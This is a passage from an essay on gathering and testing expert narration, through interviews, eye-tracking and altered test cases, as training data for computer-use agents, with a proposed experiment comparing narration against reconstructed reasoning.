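The probes can bring out cues the expert noticed and options they rejected, which may not show on a screen. The interviews take considerable time and work. One study that Brown and colleagues describe collected more than 51 hours of interviews from 31 people, or about 100 minutes each, and the researchers then had to analyse them. The interviewer also needs to know the field fairly well. Shorter versions are easier to learn, though. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports that graduate students could collect accurate, relevant material with a simplified set of interviews after a six-hour workshop.

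Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget things or make up knowledge to give their decision a stronger rationale. Telling the story back should catch some of the forgetting. They respond to the problem of made-up reasons by saying that the method doesn't aim for a precise account of what happened. This is reasonable for training managers, but a developer who wants the analyst's actual decision process needs a precise account.

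Militello cites older research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests they weren't improvising each time, but people can also repeat a mistaken story consistently.

Another check is to build test cases from the interviews and see whether experts do better on them than novices. Militello and a team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati interviewed 14 doctors about patients with possible sepsis and designed simulated cases from the incidents they described. Another 18 doctors tried the cases and recognised sepsis in 19 of 54 simulations. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the test was too small to show that experts did better.

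The critical decision method also misses routine decisions because it starts with an incident the expert found challenging. The analyst would probably choose the director's payment and never mention the £310.

Giving everyone the same simulated incident avoids some of these problems. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2023), Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthesiologists work through four simulated emergencies and interviewed them after each one. They first analysed 64 transcripts and found that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case differently. A developer could similarly give ten analysts the same accounts. If the analysts then disagreed about a discrepancy, it couldn't be because they had looked at different companies.

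Weinger, Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts for the Society for Simulation in Europe 2023*, give more detail on what appears to be the same project. Each interview lasted 40 minutes and began with the participant writing down the three to five events that stood out most. Four such interviews with each of 102 people would take 272 hours.

The interviews may also change how the expert works. Of 42 anaesthesiologists who filled in a survey after their fourth interview, 83% agreed that what they had learned from the interviews might change their practice. The analyst may check accounts a little differently after a developer interviews her, so it would be sensible to collect the silent recordings first.

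### Seeing where she looked

Eye-tracking can give people a more detailed reminder than an ordinary replay. White, Braund and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, had four doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while leading trauma teams in ten real emergencies. The glasses recorded video from the doctor's point of view, with a marker showing where he was looking. Within a week, each doctor watched his video and described what he had been thinking, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes.

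One doctor described a decision much like the analyst's scroll. A junior colleague had reported a change in a patient's pupils, which can be an important sign after a head injury. The doctor didn't think the change was clinically significant and did nothing. A record of his actions alone would not have shown that he had considered the change.

All the doctors said the videos helped them remember their thoughts more accurately. Their reports are weak evidence of this, because White and colleagues didn't compare the method with an ordinary replay and had no independent record of the thoughts. The marker can also suggest a false memory. A doctor who sees it resting on the monitor may conclude that he was checking the patient's blood pressure, but one participant said he often looked at the monitor while thinking about something else. In the analyst's case, eye-tracking could show that she looked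 at both totals, but not how she interpreted the difference.

### What would have changed the decision?

The last pass of the critical decision method comes closest to asking what the person would have done if the facts had been different, but interviewers often use it for other purposes. In a hospital study that Brown and colleagues describe, interviewers asked doctors how a novice might have behaved, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give. The answers can improve training, but they don't show which facts the decision depended on.

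A developer could instead ask the analyst about one fact at a time, such as whether she would have scrolled on if the gap had been £3,000, or if there had been no bank charges that month. Each question takes only a minute or two, but she has no such case to remember, so she may describe the rule she thinks she ought to follow.

The developer should therefore test her answers as predictions. If she agrees in advance to occasional test files, the developer can later mix altered accounts into her ordinary work and see what she does. Xie and colleagues judged people's words by how well those words helped predict other choices, and altered accounts would extend that test to the facts she said were important.

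### Two moments with notes

For interviews about simulated incidents, Militello uses a form that lists the main events and, for each one, the person's actions, their assessment of the situation, the critical cues and the errors a less experienced person might make. For training data, it would also help to record where each statement came from. Here is an invented record for two of the analyst's actions:

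| | Action 58: scrolls past the £310 gap | Action 203: stops at the director's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Said while working | "Three hundred and ten, charges, fine" | "Hang on" |
| Where she looked | Both totals, then the bank charges | The amount, the date, the director's name |
| First comment on the replay | "Bank charges. They enter them late." | "There was no invoice." |
| Problem with that comment | None found | She looked for the invoice only after she had stopped |
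| Second comment, with the replay paused earlier | Not needed | "It was a round sum, just before the year end." |
| Other options she considered | None | Leaving it for the auditors |
| What would have changed her decision | "No bank charges that month" | "A less round number" |
| What she did with altered accounts | Without the bank charges, she queried the gap | She still stopped when the sum was £19,847, but scrolled on when the date was in June |

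At action 58, all the evidence supports bank charges as the reason. A developer could reasonably train an agent on that reason and reject a reconstructed thought about the gap being too small.

At action 203, her first comment relied on something she learned later. Her second was only partly right, because the date seems to have influenced her but the round number apparently didn't. Without the altered accounts, the training data would have included a false reason in her own words. One altered file is weak evidence because she might have had a lapse, so the developer would want several versions of each change.

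Annotating every action would take too long. At ten minutes each, 240 actions would take 40 hours. A developer could instead annotate about five moments per session, some that she chooses and some picked at random, and use them to estimate how reliable her narration of the rest is.

### A direct test of narration

Better records still might not produce better agents. To find out, a developer could train copies of the same base model on the same recorded actions, with different text beside them:

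- The first copy gets no text.
- The second gets the analyst's narration of those actions.
- The third gets reasoning that another model has reconstructed.
- The fourth gets her narration of other tasks, attached to the wrong actions.

The mismatched narration controls for the possibility that any text in an accountant's voice would help. All the texts should be similar in length, since reconstructed thoughts are usually much longer than speech.

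The developer would also have to decide how much the model writing the reconstructed reasoning can see. *EvoCUA* treats the rest of the recorded path as known when its model explains an action. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets only the task, the earlier actions with their reconstructed thoughts, the current action and the screenshot. The second method allows a fairer comparison with narration, because the analyst didn't know what would happen next either.

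In the training cases, the analyst's actions should be consistent with more than one reason, as they were for the 72 discrepancies. The test cases should be ones where those reasons would lead to different actions, such as a £4,000 discrepancy with a long-standing supplier. The analyst would work through the test cases in silence, and the model's predictions would be compared with what she did. She should do some of them twice, because no model can reliably predict her actions if she is inconsistent.

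Suppose there are 200 test cases, and the model trained on her narration gets 70% right while another gets 60%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The gap of 0.10 is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

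So 200 cases are barely enough. If the true gap were ten points, an experiment of this size would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance about 44% of the time. With 350 cases per model, it would miss about 20% of the time.

Testing every model on the same cases can help, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they differ. Suppose only the narration model is right on 40 cases and only the other model is right on 20. The gap is still ten points, but it is now 20/√60, or about 2.6, standard errors.

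These calculations account only for chance in which test cases were chosen. Training the same model twice can also give different results, so the developer should repeat the training several times for each kind of text. The developer should then repeat the experiment with other analysts.

### What the results would mean

The table gives some possible results, as the percentage of test cases each model gets right:

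| No text | Her narration | Reconstructed reasoning | Mismatched narration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | Her words contain something about her decisions that the other model couldn't infer |
| 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 | Relevant reasons help, but a model can supply them |
| 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Text of this kind helps even when it doesn't fit the actions |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | The reconstructed reasons are closer to how she decides, or easier to learn from |
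| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Her reasons aren't in the text, or the models didn't learn to use them |

If all the models did equally well, the developer could give the first accountant's narration to a second accountant and ask them to predict her choices. If the second accountant predicted them better than colleagues who had seen only her actions, the narration contained useful information that the model had failed to learn. If not, the narration probably didn't contain that information.

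The first result would best justify paying for narration. Showing that the agent acts on the reasons it writes would still need a separate test.

### The closest published tests

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes a similar test with simulated agents and much simpler explanations. The agents learned to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object stood out by colour, another by shape and another by texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents that had also learned to give explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

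Those agents learned by reinforcement learning. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same pattern in agents that learned only from an expert's behaviour, which is closer to training on recordings.

These results show that explanations can settle a question that actions leave open. They also suggest that a wrong explanation could mislead an agent, because the training examples fitted all three features equally well and agents followed whichever one the explanations mentioned. If the analyst says she goes by size but actually goes by supplier, an agent might learn to go by size. The test should therefore compare the agent's choices with what she does on the test cases, not with the reasons she gives.

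Studies of online shopping use real people but record few of the shoppers' own reasons. *OPeRA* (2025) is a dataset of shopping sessions in which shoppers sometimes said why they had acted. *Customer-R1* (2025) trains models on a filtered version with 5,856 actions by 49 people. This version includes only 207 of the shoppers' reasons, about one for every 28 actions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons for the other actions. Training on this mixture can't show whether the shoppers' reasons were better than the generated ones.

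*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compares models trained with and without reconstructed reasoning. Most of the models predicted shoppers' actions better when trained with it. The model that wrote the reasoning had seen examples of real shoppers thinking aloud, but according to the paper, the text wasn't meant to replicate what the shoppers had thought. The paper doesn't compare the reconstructed reasoning with shoppers' own narration of the same actions, or with mismatched narration.

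Adding those comparisons wouldn't take much more of the analyst's time. If she spent two minutes on each of 200 test cases, she would finish in under seven hours. Companies already pay for narrated recordings.
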